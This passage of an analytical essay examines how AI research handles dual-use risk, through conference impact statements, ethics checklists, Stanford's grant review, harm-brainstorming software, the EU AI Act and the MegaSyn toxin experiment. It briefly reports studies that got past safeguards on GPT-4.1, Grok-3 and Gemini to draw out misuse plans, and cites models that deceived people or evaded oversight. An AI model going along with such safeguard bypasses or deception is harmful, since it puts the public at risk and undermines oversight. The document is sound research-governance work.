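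The GPT-3 statement was the longest, at 4,337 words. It alone raises the average for language-processing papers from 223 words to 340. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis, and other teams had no one in that role. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and just under half had spent less than one hour.

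Nobody has counted exactly how many statements named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym of "negative" in 80% of statements and at least one synonym of "positive" in 90%. They call this a crude proxy. An author can describe a harm without using a synonym of "negative", or use one without naming a specific harm.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 of the statements and sorted their contents by theme. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and some declared that their work had no negative effects. Others described the benefits at length and added a short caveat near the end. One team working on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, conceded that any such method could have military uses and added, "Our work is no exception." That is probably true, but it applies equally to every other paper on reinforcement learning, so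 readers learn nothing specific about this one.

The statements also varied in how specific they were. Of the 300, 193 (64.3%) mentioned who might be affected, for better or worse, though often they named only a broad field such as healthcare. Only 31 (10.3%) mentioned timing, and those rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate from long-term effects. A few were much more specific, such as one that worked through the consequences of the paper's method for parole decisions.

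One group argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. Most authors did not attempt this kind of argument about marginal risk. To be convincing, the argument would need an estimate of uplift, because a small technical advance can still make misuse much easier.

Bias was a more common topic than misuse. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 72 of the 300 statements (24%) discussed bias or fairness, 58 (19.3%) discussed privacy, and 18 (6%) discussed effects on the media, chiefly misinformation. These counts include benefits as well as harms, since some authors wrote that their work would reduce bias or protect privacy. In the full set, the words "bias", "biases" and "fairness" occur 884 times in total, and "malicious" occurs 113 times.

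The real difference may be smaller than it looks from these numbers. "Bias" is also a technical term in statistics, and authors can describe misuse without the word "malicious". A statement about privacy may concern a careless leak or surveillance by a police state. Neither study counted misuse as a separate category. Still, many authors seem to have used the section to discuss unintended harms, which Kaffee and colleagues exclude from their definition of dual use. A conference that wants authors to think about threat actors probably has to ask about them separately.

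### Forty-eight answers from language researchers

Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist for that purpose. They first surveyed researchers and practitioners in language processing between April and June 2022, advertising the survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed it.

Among those 48, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to limit misuse of their work, 31.8% said they did nothing. The most common precaution, at 22.7%, was choosing tasks that seemed unlikely to enable harm. The respondents did not explain how they recognised such tasks. One hoped that "niche tasks" would not generalise into something harmful.

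The sample is too small and too unusual to represent the field. Even a random sample of 48 people would give the 77% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this one was not random. The survey's title stated the topic, so people who cared about misuse were more likely to finish, as Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America. A few were hostile, including one who wrote "Please don't ruin science", but the sample most likely overstates the field's concern about dual use. If almost a third of such an interested group did nothing to prevent misuse, the share in the whole field could well be higher.

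Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support, and 14% had no access to support on dual use. The gap between concern and action may therefore partly reflect a lack of help as well as a lack of interest.

### The eight questions

Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist with five questions about what others could do with an artefact and three about prevention. They intended the first five for use at the start of a project and again before publication.

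| Question, in short | What an answer can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did you state the intended use? | What the authors planned, so that others can recognise a departure from it | Uses the authors did not plan |
| 2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | That the authors see a connection with monitoring people | Whether it would let anyone monitor more people than they already can |
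| 3. Could it have a military application? | An application the authors know about | Whether that application would do harm or good |
| 4. Could someone use it to harm or oppress people, especially marginalised groups? | Which groups the authors think are at risk | Risks to groups whose situation the authors don't understand |
| 5. Could someone use it to manipulate people, for example with disinformation? | That the output could mislead or polarise people | How persuasive it would be, or how much cheaper than human writing |
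| 6. Did you use your institution's or other resources to limit misuse? | Whether the authors looked for help, such as a restrictive licence | Whether the measure would stop anybody |
| 7. Did your institution give you ethics training that covered misuse? | Gaps in the institution's teaching | Anything about the risks of this project |
| 8. Did your ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? | Whether someone outside the team examined it | How thorough the review was, or whether a "no" means that the board never does such reviews |

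Questions 2 to 5 all concern what is possible, and for a general-purpose language model the answer to each is yes. The answers could distinguish such a model from a program that splits text into sentences, but they could not show which of two language models is more dangerous. To show that, authors would have to describe the threat actors and estimate the uplift each model gives them. The checklist has no questions about threat actors, uplift, good uses, or what existing tools can do.

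Kaffee and colleagues wanted the first question to draw out all of a researcher's concerns, but researchers can answer it fully by describing only the use they hope for.

The topics come from harms that the survey's respondents had named, but Kaffee and colleagues left some out. They omitted crime because they considered it too broad and thought the other questions could cover it. That was an unfortunate choice, because fraud is prominent among the misuses of ChatGPT that OpenAI later documented. The hospital laboratory with the voice-copying tool could answer all eight questions without mentioning the swindler who phones a pensioner.

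Question 8 may be the most informative because it brings in another person's judgement. But ethics boards currently examine mostly risks to study participants, so a board may approve a project without considering what other people could do with the results.

### Recognised risks and missing countermeasures

In computer security, the danger of misuse is hard to overlook. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced language-model agents for offensive security, which means testing a system's defences by attacking it. A criminal could use such an agent to attack someone who never agreed to a test.

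Authors recognised this dual-use risk in 57% of the papers, but only 15% of the papers contained a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds: reporting a new weakness or a way around safeguards to the developer of the affected software or model, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. If general security advice is also counted, the share rises to about a third.

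Researchers were much more careful about their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described at least one measure to keep the agent from causing damage during the research, such as running it in an isolated environment. These measures protect the laboratory and the immediate target, but they don't prevent misuse by someone who later downloads the agent. The source code was public for 39% of the agents. For another 7%, the researchers said they had withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons.

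Nine papers described a way to deliberately bypass a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the company that made the model. This omission is notable because researchers in the field customarily report software flaws to the maker. The one team that found a new software vulnerability reported it.

The audit covers what authors reported, which may differ from what they did. In 43% of the papers, the authors didn't say whether their code was available, and some of them may have kept it private to prevent misuse. Happe and Cito tested the most generous reading by counting every such silence and any general advice as a countermeasure, and by taking laboratory precautions to mean that the authors had recognised the risk. On that reading, 96% of the papers show recognition and 70% a countermeasure, so a gap remains, though a much smaller one.

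Coding the papers also required judgement. The first author did it alone, then compared the results with those of two language models, and both authors reviewed the disagreements. They have relevant expertise, having published on such agents, and one of their papers served as a starting point for the search, but outsiders might have coded some papers differently.

Most of the 54 papers predate the stricter ethics rules that six security conferences set for 2026. All six can reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security has the most demanding rule, which requires authors to weigh harms against benefits, explain their decision to go ahead, and either describe countermeasures or list the remaining risks. By comparison, only 37% of the audited papers had a separate ethics section.

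### Routine answers and shifted responsibility

Critics of such requirements expect authors to write whatever gets a paper accepted. Prunkl and colleagues warned in early 2021 that researchers might treat ethics as a formality to complete after the research. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, had dropped the impact statement from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. Vague guidance leaves authors unsure what to write, but adding detail may lead them to copy stock phrases.

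In their 2020 impact statements, some authors copied the sentence NeurIPS offered for work with no foreseeable consequences for society. Others wrote only about benefits to their technical field. A statement can do harm if it reassures readers that somebody has checked for risks when nobody has done so seriously.

Language models have since made stock text easier to produce. NeurIPS lets authors use any tool to write a paper, provided they take responsibility for the content, so they can have a model draft a plausible paragraph on misuse in seconds. The length and fluency of a statement are now weaker evidence of reflection than they were in 2020. Organisers can also use language models to check papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an experiment at that year's NeurIPS in which a model compared submissions with the conference's standards and only the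 authors saw the results, which the paper presents as a low-risk use. Such an assistant might notice a missing explanation, but it would have trouble telling whether authors believed an explanation they gave.

Critics raise two objections about responsibility that seem to contradict each other. Prunkl and colleagues fear that too much responsibility falls on individual researchers, who know the technology but usually have no training in judging its social effects. Kaffee and colleagues cite criticism by David Widder and Dawn Nafus that checklists move responsibility away from the people who create a system. Both can happen with the same form, for example when a doctoral student fills it in alone, the university and the conference then regard the matter as settled, and the student recommends in the paper that users take care.

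The 2020 statements offer some evidence for this. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of them, and in 72 the authors indicated who should act against possible harms. Sometimes they meant themselves or other researchers, and sometimes companies, practitioners or policymakers. In another 22 statements, they recommended action without indicating who should take it.

Defenders of the statements reply that one year was too short a trial. Ashurst and colleagues note that authors had little guidance, few examples and no reason to put in much effort. Even so, three quarters of the theorists wrote something when they could have declined. Prunkl and colleagues suggest stronger incentives, including prizes for good statements and outside experts to assess them. Poor results under weak incentives don't prove that the idea is hopeless, though better statements would take up reviewers' time, which is already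 scarce at large conferences.

Kaffee and colleagues defend checklists as a starting point for people new to the subject, and point to medicine, where simple checklists have reduced human error. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone in an operating theatre can see whether a colleague has carried out a step, while a reviewer cannot see whether an author has thought hard about misuse.

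Publishing completed checklists might help, because readers can then catch answers that the paper contradicts. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with that year's EMNLP, a large language-processing conference. But authors who fear legal trouble or bad publicity may be less candid if their answers are public.

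Happe and Cito write that "an ethics statement is not an ethics practice" and would instead ask authors to explain which concrete steps prevent harm and what harm they accept. This is the most promising reply to the objection, because a reader can check whether a download page restricts access or whether a paper contains advice for defenders. An author could still choose a weak measure, but reviewers would have something specific to criticise.

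### Effects on research decisions

None of these studies shows that a statement or a checklist changed what researchers decided to study, build or release. Nanayakkara and colleagues considered the possibility and concluded that it was too early to know. Most of the statements they read were reflections on finished work, partly because NeurIPS had announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. They suggested interviewing researchers and tracking how their work changed over the years. Kaffee and colleagues proposed their checklist without testing it on any projects.

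In the audit of security papers, 52% of those whose authors recognised dual use offered defenders general advice or a stronger countermeasure, compared with 9% of the others. For concrete countermeasures alone, the figures were 23% and 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first comparison is weak evidence of an effect, but it cannot show that writing about a risk makes people act on it, because researchers who worry about misuse are probably more likely to do both.

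The clearest documented effect is that 11 of the 13 papers sent to the NeurIPS ethics advisers in 2020 were rejected or had to be changed. These decisions came from a review that could reject papers, and the concerns included unsuitable datasets as well as possible misuse. The review took place after the research was complete, and NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper online before it is reviewed, so a rejection may exclude the paper from the conference without keeping a risky method private.

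A conference could test the effect of its questions directly. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process. It could ask some randomly chosen authors additional questions about misuse when they register a paper, then compare what the two groups release. This would help show whether the questions affect the release of code and weights, but it would reveal little about their effect on the choice of research topic, because authors have usually spent months on a project before they register the paper.

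## Misuse review before a system is built

A review of the proposal or the first prototype can still change the task, the training data, the interface, or the decision to build the system at all, whereas a conference reviews a paper after the work is finished. For example, the hospital laboratory with the voice-copying tool could decide at this stage to train only a model that needs an hour of speech, instead of one that needs thirty seconds, which it would have to guard once trained.

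### What a team can change before training

In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) describe early options for limiting misuse of AI models trained on biological data. Developers can leave out data that would give a model dangerous abilities, but only before training. They can also plan for controlled access and set aside money for later safety tests. As a last resort, reviewers can recommend against building a model that would greatly help misuse and bring few benefits.

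Misuse is hardest to foresee before a system is built, because nobody has seen what it can do. Hanke and colleagues think the problem is manageable for narrow models. A team that sets out to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system should assume it will succeed, so a reviewer can judge that ability from the proposal. General-purpose models are harder to review because they can acquire abilities their developers never planned. In February 2019, OpenAI left code completion off its list of uses for GPT-2, even though it had the finished model to examine.

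A team that doesn't know what a model will be able to do can partly make up for this by deciding in advance how it will respond to test results. Hanke and colleagues give the example of a developer who commits, before training, to offer a model only through a controlled platform if tests show it can predict viable variants of viruses that were not in its training data. The developer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model will have this ability, but someone still has to think of testing for it.

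Hanke and colleagues' review is still a proposal. In universities, it would rely on the lead researcher to flag a model, and they admit that researchers may keep quiet if a review could cost them money or future funding. Stanford University avoids this problem by requiring a statement from every applicant for certain grants.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (*ESR*, 2021) designed and ran it to fill the gap left by ethics boards that focus on study participants. Under US federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results, and most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without their review. Because researchers need funding, the organisers arranged for an AI institute at the university to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the new review.

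1. Applicants submit a statement of at least one page with their proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then explain what researchers in their field should do about such risks and how their own design follows those principles.
2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and forwards the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants don't see.
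4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond to its comments.
5. Those applicants explain or change their plans, by email or in a meeting, until the panel is satisfied. If no acceptable plan emerges, the panel can recommend against funding.
6. The institute makes the final decision and releases the money.

The organisers began asking for countermeasures because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. That argument can be legitimate if evidence supports it. One team wanted to build remote-sensing models for sustainability work, and acknowledged that authoritarian states could use them for mass surveillance. It argued that the added risk was small because those states could already collect the data to train their own. The panellists replied that this assumed malicious users would find other datasets more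 attractive, and suggested that the team find out how people in each area were currently surveyed. An estimate of marginal risk needs that kind of evidence, but the panel approved the project without requiring a response.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. The review's value that year therefore depends on whether it changed the projects.

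Few funders push applicants as hard on possible harms as Stanford does. Prunkl and colleagues noted in 2021 that funders' criteria tend to mention only public benefits, so applicants have little incentive to bring up harms. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme was closer to Stanford's approach. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, all applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and staff or outside experts then checked the proposals in line for funding.

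### What applicants changed and what the panel noticed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects and heard back from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their research design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who did not have to respond to the panel would go through it again only if required.

Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change that resulted from the review, six expected it to shape projects that were still at an early stage, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about. The largest change was at an engineering team studying well-being in buildings, which considered making privacy its main research question. Another researcher changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use.

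The survey probably makes the review look somewhat more effective than it was. Some applicants had chosen this grant because of the review, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a new design. A response that satisfied the panel could be weak. One team planned a sensor to detect stress at work and foresaw that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use it. The panel asked for specific design features to address this but, after some discussion, accepted a promise to explain the design's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. Those explanations may influence other researchers, but an oppressive employer can ignore them.

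The review seems to find misuses that teams have missed. Panellists raised issues missing from the applicants' statements for 26 of the 35 small projects. Ten statements had mentioned dual use, which Bernstein and colleagues defined as others co-opting the technology for nefarious purposes. Panellists raised it as a new issue for eight projects, which would increase the number with a recognised misuse from 10 to 18 if none of the eight were among the original ten. Some applicants may have thought of a misuse and left it out, and nobody checked how plausible the panel's additions were. This is still better evidence than any study of conference checklists offers, because it separates what the team wrote from what outsiders added.

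Expecting a review can also make a team look harder for possible harms. One engineer recalled that nobody wanted to be embarrassed by missing an obvious harm, so the team decided to spend two hours thinking of ways to misuse its technology.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse was identified as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%. These figures combine the applicants' statements with the panel's comments, so they don't show how many misuses the panel added. They are also hard to compare with the first year's, because the projects had changed and the form had been rewritten. The organisers added sample risks and more specific questions after early applicants complained that the form was too vague.

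While reading the samples, a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use their software to develop poisons. The researchers promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users, so it judged this response too weak and asked for more. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and came back for help. In response, the organisers developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

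The review was less helpful for weighing good uses against bad ones. A medical researcher told Bernstein and colleagues that this was the hard part and that the review had not helped with it. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-2 in 2019, after nine months of study.

### Software that suggests harms

A panel of professors cannot read every prototype, and many people who build on language models never apply for a grant. Some researchers have therefore written software that suggests possible harms for designers to consider. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools, including one that summarises harms reported in online articles and another that sorts possible uses into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act.

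*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a grid to generate examples of possible harms. The user describes a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and lists ways it could go wrong. A language model suggests who might be affected, such as the applicant, the applicant's family and the hiring manager. The grid has a row for each of these people and a column for each type of error. For every cell, the tool writes a short scenario that ends in an unfinished sentence. One scenario might put the reader in the place of a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected, and end with "you may be harmed because". GPT-3 and paid workers from an online platform then complete the sentences.

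This produced 4,113 answers across five planned systems, and Buçinca and colleagues judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not a harm. People and GPT-3 together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For software that checks employees' messages for toxic language, people named an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 named 14.1, and the two together named 19.2. Part of this increase must come from pooling the answers, since a larger set is likely to contain more kinds of harm whoever writes it.

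Nine professionals who work on responsible AI then brainstormed harms on their own before looking at the software's results. All of them found plausible harms in the results that they thought they would have missed, such as stress among content moderators. Some worried that the lists would be long to sort through, or that teams would copy the answers and stop thinking. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the software mainly as a second check after a team has tried to list the harms itself.

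AHA! is less useful for finding misuse because its scenarios start from a system's errors. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that harm can also come from malicious use, and a few such cases appeared anyway, including one in which someone sends toxic emails from a colleague's account to get the colleague fired. In early trials, when the scenario didn't specify how an organisation would use the system's output, both people and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses. The researchers wanted descriptions of consequences, so they specified the use. The earlier version might work better for finding misuse.

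*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes software that helps designers consider misuse. It runs alongside the tool in which a designer writes instructions for a language model. The software compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and harms, and displays a warning if many are similar. A language model then suggests uses and labels each as intended, high-stakes or misuse. The designer can open a tree that branches from uses to the people affected and then to harms, and can edit, delete or add entries.

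Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Each first had ten minutes, without help, to list harms from an email summariser. They then practised on a toxic-language detector, using Farsight, a simpler version without the tree, or a written guide based on existing resources. Finally, they had ten minutes to list harms from an article summariser, again without help.

| Aid used for practice | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
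|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Simpler version | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Because all three groups had the same practice, the improvement probably came from the software. The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that quality stayed the same. This is weak evidence because the raters barely agreed with each other, and such inconsistent ratings could easily hide a real difference in quality. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

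The totals also don't count misuses separately. Wang and colleagues concluded from recordings of participants thinking aloud that both versions of Farsight led people to consider scammers, hackers and other malicious users more than the guide did. The software also suggested some uses that a designer might easily miss, such as hate groups using the toxicity detector to find recruits. Farsight therefore probably helps designers find misuses they would have overlooked, especially since many participants had never tried to list an AI system's harms before. There is no evidence that it would help an experienced security team.

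Finding a misuse is only a small part of an analysis. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that includes malicious uses among its six categories of risk and has a language model write each new risk in under ten words. That is enough to start a discussion but leaves almost no room to describe a threat actor or estimate uplift.

### Malicious reuses proposed by language models

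In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (January 2026), Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models could work out misuses in much more detail. They chose 51 recent papers on language processing that seemed open to misuse. After getting around the safeguards of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had each model write one plan for misusing each paper's data, methods or tools, which produced 153 plans.

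All three models produced plans that Hashemi and colleagues considered harmful and technically plausible in all five research areas they tested. In one plan, GPT-4.1 proposed misusing a tool that measures bias in language models, which its developers had built to make the models fairer. The plan was to find biases that nobody would detect and exploit them in covert manipulation campaigns. A research team could easily miss this misuse because it uses a safety tool to find what safety checks overlook.

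Each model then scored all the plans from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. GPT-4.1 gave the highest scores overall, Gemini gave the lowest, and Grok's were in between. The scores were closest for harmfulness. Gemini rated feasibility lower than the other two, while GPT-4.1 rated soundness higher. The scores therefore differed most on whether a plan would work, which an analyst has to know to estimate uplift. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people still need to make these judgments.

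The models only simulated carrying out their plans, so a high score doesn't mean that a plan would succeed. The experiment compared the models with each other, not with the researchers who wrote the 51 papers, so it cannot show how many of these misuses those researchers had missed. Much stronger models have since appeared, and they may judge feasibility better. But a more capable model would probably also write better plans, and a criminal could use the same method to get them.

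### The EU's duty to consider foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to carry out some analysis of misuse. Providers are broadly the companies or other bodies that develop such a system and put it on the EU market or into service under their own name. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applications, marking exams or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. They also include AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices.

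Providers must estimate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must design the system to remove or reduce those risks as far as technically feasible, add controls for any that remain, and warn users in the instructions. They must also update the analysis throughout the system's life.

The EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as any use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This is broader than deliberate misuse, since a manager who uses a tool built for sorting job applications to decide whom to dismiss could fall under the definition without wishing anyone harm. However, the duty to assess such misuse applies to high-risk systems, so it covers far fewer systems than a general dual-use analysis would. A text generator such as GPT-2 is not high-risk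 in itself, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that the Act also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. A university team that only studies a system has no duty under these rules. A company that plans to sell one still has a reason to start early, because having to change the design just before launch would be expensive.

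Under the 2024 text, the duty was to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duty may start later than originally planned.

The Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse but doesn't give them a method for finding it. A provider could fill in its risk file without consulting anyone outside the company. The word "foreseeable" gives providers some reason to look further, because they would struggle to defend missing a misuse already reported in the news, but it gives them much less reason to look for new misuses.

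### Grading deception research by its risks

The Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but researchers may still build deceptive systems to study them. Starace and colleagues want more structure for this research and propose sorting it into four levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A laboratory needs the same protection against a dangerous virus whether its researchers are making a vaccine or a weapon, and Starace and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deception.

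Reviewers would assess potential misuse on five criteria: how many of five basic ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether the harm could be undone, how many people it could affect, and whether those people are less able to protect themselves. The worst result on any criterion sets the project's level. For example, a planned game character that wins players' trust and then betrays them might cause only mild, brief harm to a few players. But if those players are young children, the last criterion alone could move the project up to level 3.

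Level 1 requires only ordinary documentation. Level 2 adds access controls and publication guidelines. At level 3, the team must also develop ways to detect and limit the deception, under institutional oversight. Level 4 covers methods that could cause irreversible harm or are designed to escape detection, and requires notice to a regulator, an outside security audit and limits on publication.

Ignoring intent is sensible here because nearly all researchers mean well, and a method that wins trust in a game could also help a fraudster. The rule about detection is also useful because it makes a team work on a defence before anyone needs it. But the grades leave out the benefits of the research and its marginal risk, both of which belong in a dual-use analysis. A project could reach level 4 even if criminals already had an equally good method.

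Starace and colleagues applied the levels to eight cases and found that research tended to rank higher when the deception worked under realistic conditions. Realistic conditions are therefore a useful warning sign for reviewers, but this doesn't show that the grading finds misuses a team would have missed. Reviewers can grade the severity of a misuse only after somebody has thought of it, and they also have to know that the project involves deception. Starace and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived people or evaded oversight without being trained to. A proposal to build one of those models would have given a reviewer no deceptive method to grade.

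## A drug-discovery model and a genome model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, had already built its molecule generator when its staff first asked how someone could misuse it. They then had to decide what to do about an alarming result it produced. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, considered misuse before training and left certain viruses out of the data, which limited what the model could learn.

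### An invitation to think about misuse

MegaSyn, the company's generator, designs molecules that might become drugs. It normally rewards a molecule for a predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. In 2020, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company was invited to Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted a talk on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI.

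Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina described what followed in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), which they wrote with two arms-control specialists. They admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but these seemed irrelevant to people who worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about misuse.

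For the conference, they changed MegaSyn's scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. The high predicted toxicity of the new molecules surprised the team, because the training data had not included these nerve agents.

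Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. They did not narrow the list further or make any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat.

Shahar Avin, who had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, was less surprised by the result than by how much it shocked drug researchers. He told Chemistry World that a team with good toxicity data should naturally test what happens when someone looks for toxic molecules. Urbina recalled that he and his colleagues saw the possibility within five minutes of starting to discuss it, so they had mainly lacked a reason to ask. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that many other speakers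 rethought their research when they were asked at the conference what harm it could do. A Stanford team planning software to predict toxicity noticed a similar misuse before building anything, because the grant review form listed sample risks.

Even if Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had discussed misuse earlier, it would have had no easy way to make MegaSyn safe. Drug designers need toxicity predictions to avoid harming patients, but the same predictions can help someone find poisons. The company could have planned who would get access to the tool, but removing the toxicity predictions would have made the tool worse at designing safe drugs.

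### From a list of molecules to a weapon

Someone with a list of candidate molecules would still have to make one, find out whether the prediction was right, and turn the substance into a usable weapon. If one in a hundred of the 40,000 predictions were correct, the list would contain 400 real poisons and 39,600 mistakes, and telling them apart would take much more work, a lot of it in a laboratory.

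Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected in Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that something possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She considered it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it could readily help develop a weapon.

Other critics doubted that new poisons would add much to the existing danger. The chemist Jeffrey Kovac pointed out that current chemical weapons are already very toxic, so it is unclear whether more toxic ones would make much difference. Brackmann and colleagues, who include one of the arms-control specialists behind the MegaSyn paper, think a malicious group would find it easier to copy a known agent than to develop a new one. They add that a new molecule would still count as a chemical weapon under the treaty if someone used it as one.

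This is a strong argument about marginal risk, because a group that can make a new nerve agent can probably make a known one, and a group that can make neither gains little from a longer list of possible agents. The software might help a group with skilled chemists but no experience in designing molecules more, though such a group could also choose a known agent.

Urbina accepted that many of the predictions would be wrong but thought there was a real possibility that the list contained something more potent than VX. He and his colleagues also warned that other AI tools could help people make the molecules. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that the ease of generating so many candidates could speed up weapons development. Ekins and Urbina described their work as a first step in drawing attention to the problem. The title of their follow-up letter, *A teachable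 moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), suggests a similar aim.

According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates it would then produce, but not that any of the new molecules were toxic. That seems the fairest reading. The experiment established that MegaSyn is dual-use but did not measure uplift. Similarly, the Middlebury researchers had shown that GPT-2 could write extremist text, but not how much it would help a real group.

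MegaSyn generated known chemical weapons that were missing from its training data because it had learned general relationships between the structure of molecules and their effects. Deleting a short list of known poisons from such a model's data may therefore do little to make it safe.

### Publishing the warning

The paper was itself dual-use, since it could alert both chemists and would-be poisoners to the same possibility. Ekins writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the team did not take the decision to publish lightly. The conference's organisers at Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute, approved the text before submission. The reviewers could examine details of the method that the published paper left out. In later slides, Ekins recalled that the editor and reviewers cut further details after the team had censored itself, and that publication took five months.

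These cuts could protect the details but not the central idea. OpenAI could warn people about GPT-2 while withholding the weights, but warning people that drug-design software can look for poisons gives them the idea. Software similar to MegaSyn was also freely available, so keeping MegaSyn private would not have stopped a capable reader from pursuing the idea.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, whether publication helped attackers or defenders more depends mostly on who had already thought of this misuse. Avin's reaction suggests that the idea was obvious to people who study misuse professionally. It clearly wasn't obvious to Ekins and Urbina, and a malicious person with similar training might have overlooked it too. But the paper could inform many well-meaning chemists, while very few people had both the wish and the ability to misuse it.

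Officials took an interest in the result. Ekins's slides list a contact with the White House, a phone call from the FBI, and a talk to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. Briefing these officials privately would have avoided the publicity, but it would not have reached other drug designers, whose lack of awareness was the main problem the team had found. On balance, publishing the warning without the method seems defensible. But Ekins later asked, "should it have even happened?", and recommended weighing benefits and risks before such work begins.

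The team also borrowed from the release practice for language models. Ekins's recommendations include a waiting list "like GPT-3 was initially" and a public interface that controls how people use a model. He told Scientific American that such an interface could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many a user could generate. Urbina said that some papers on new language models included more than a page and a half on misuse, but he had never seen a comparable discussion in a paper on machine learning and toxicity. This is fairly direct evidence that practices OpenAI helped start had reached another field, at least as an example to follow.

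### The viruses missing from Evo 2

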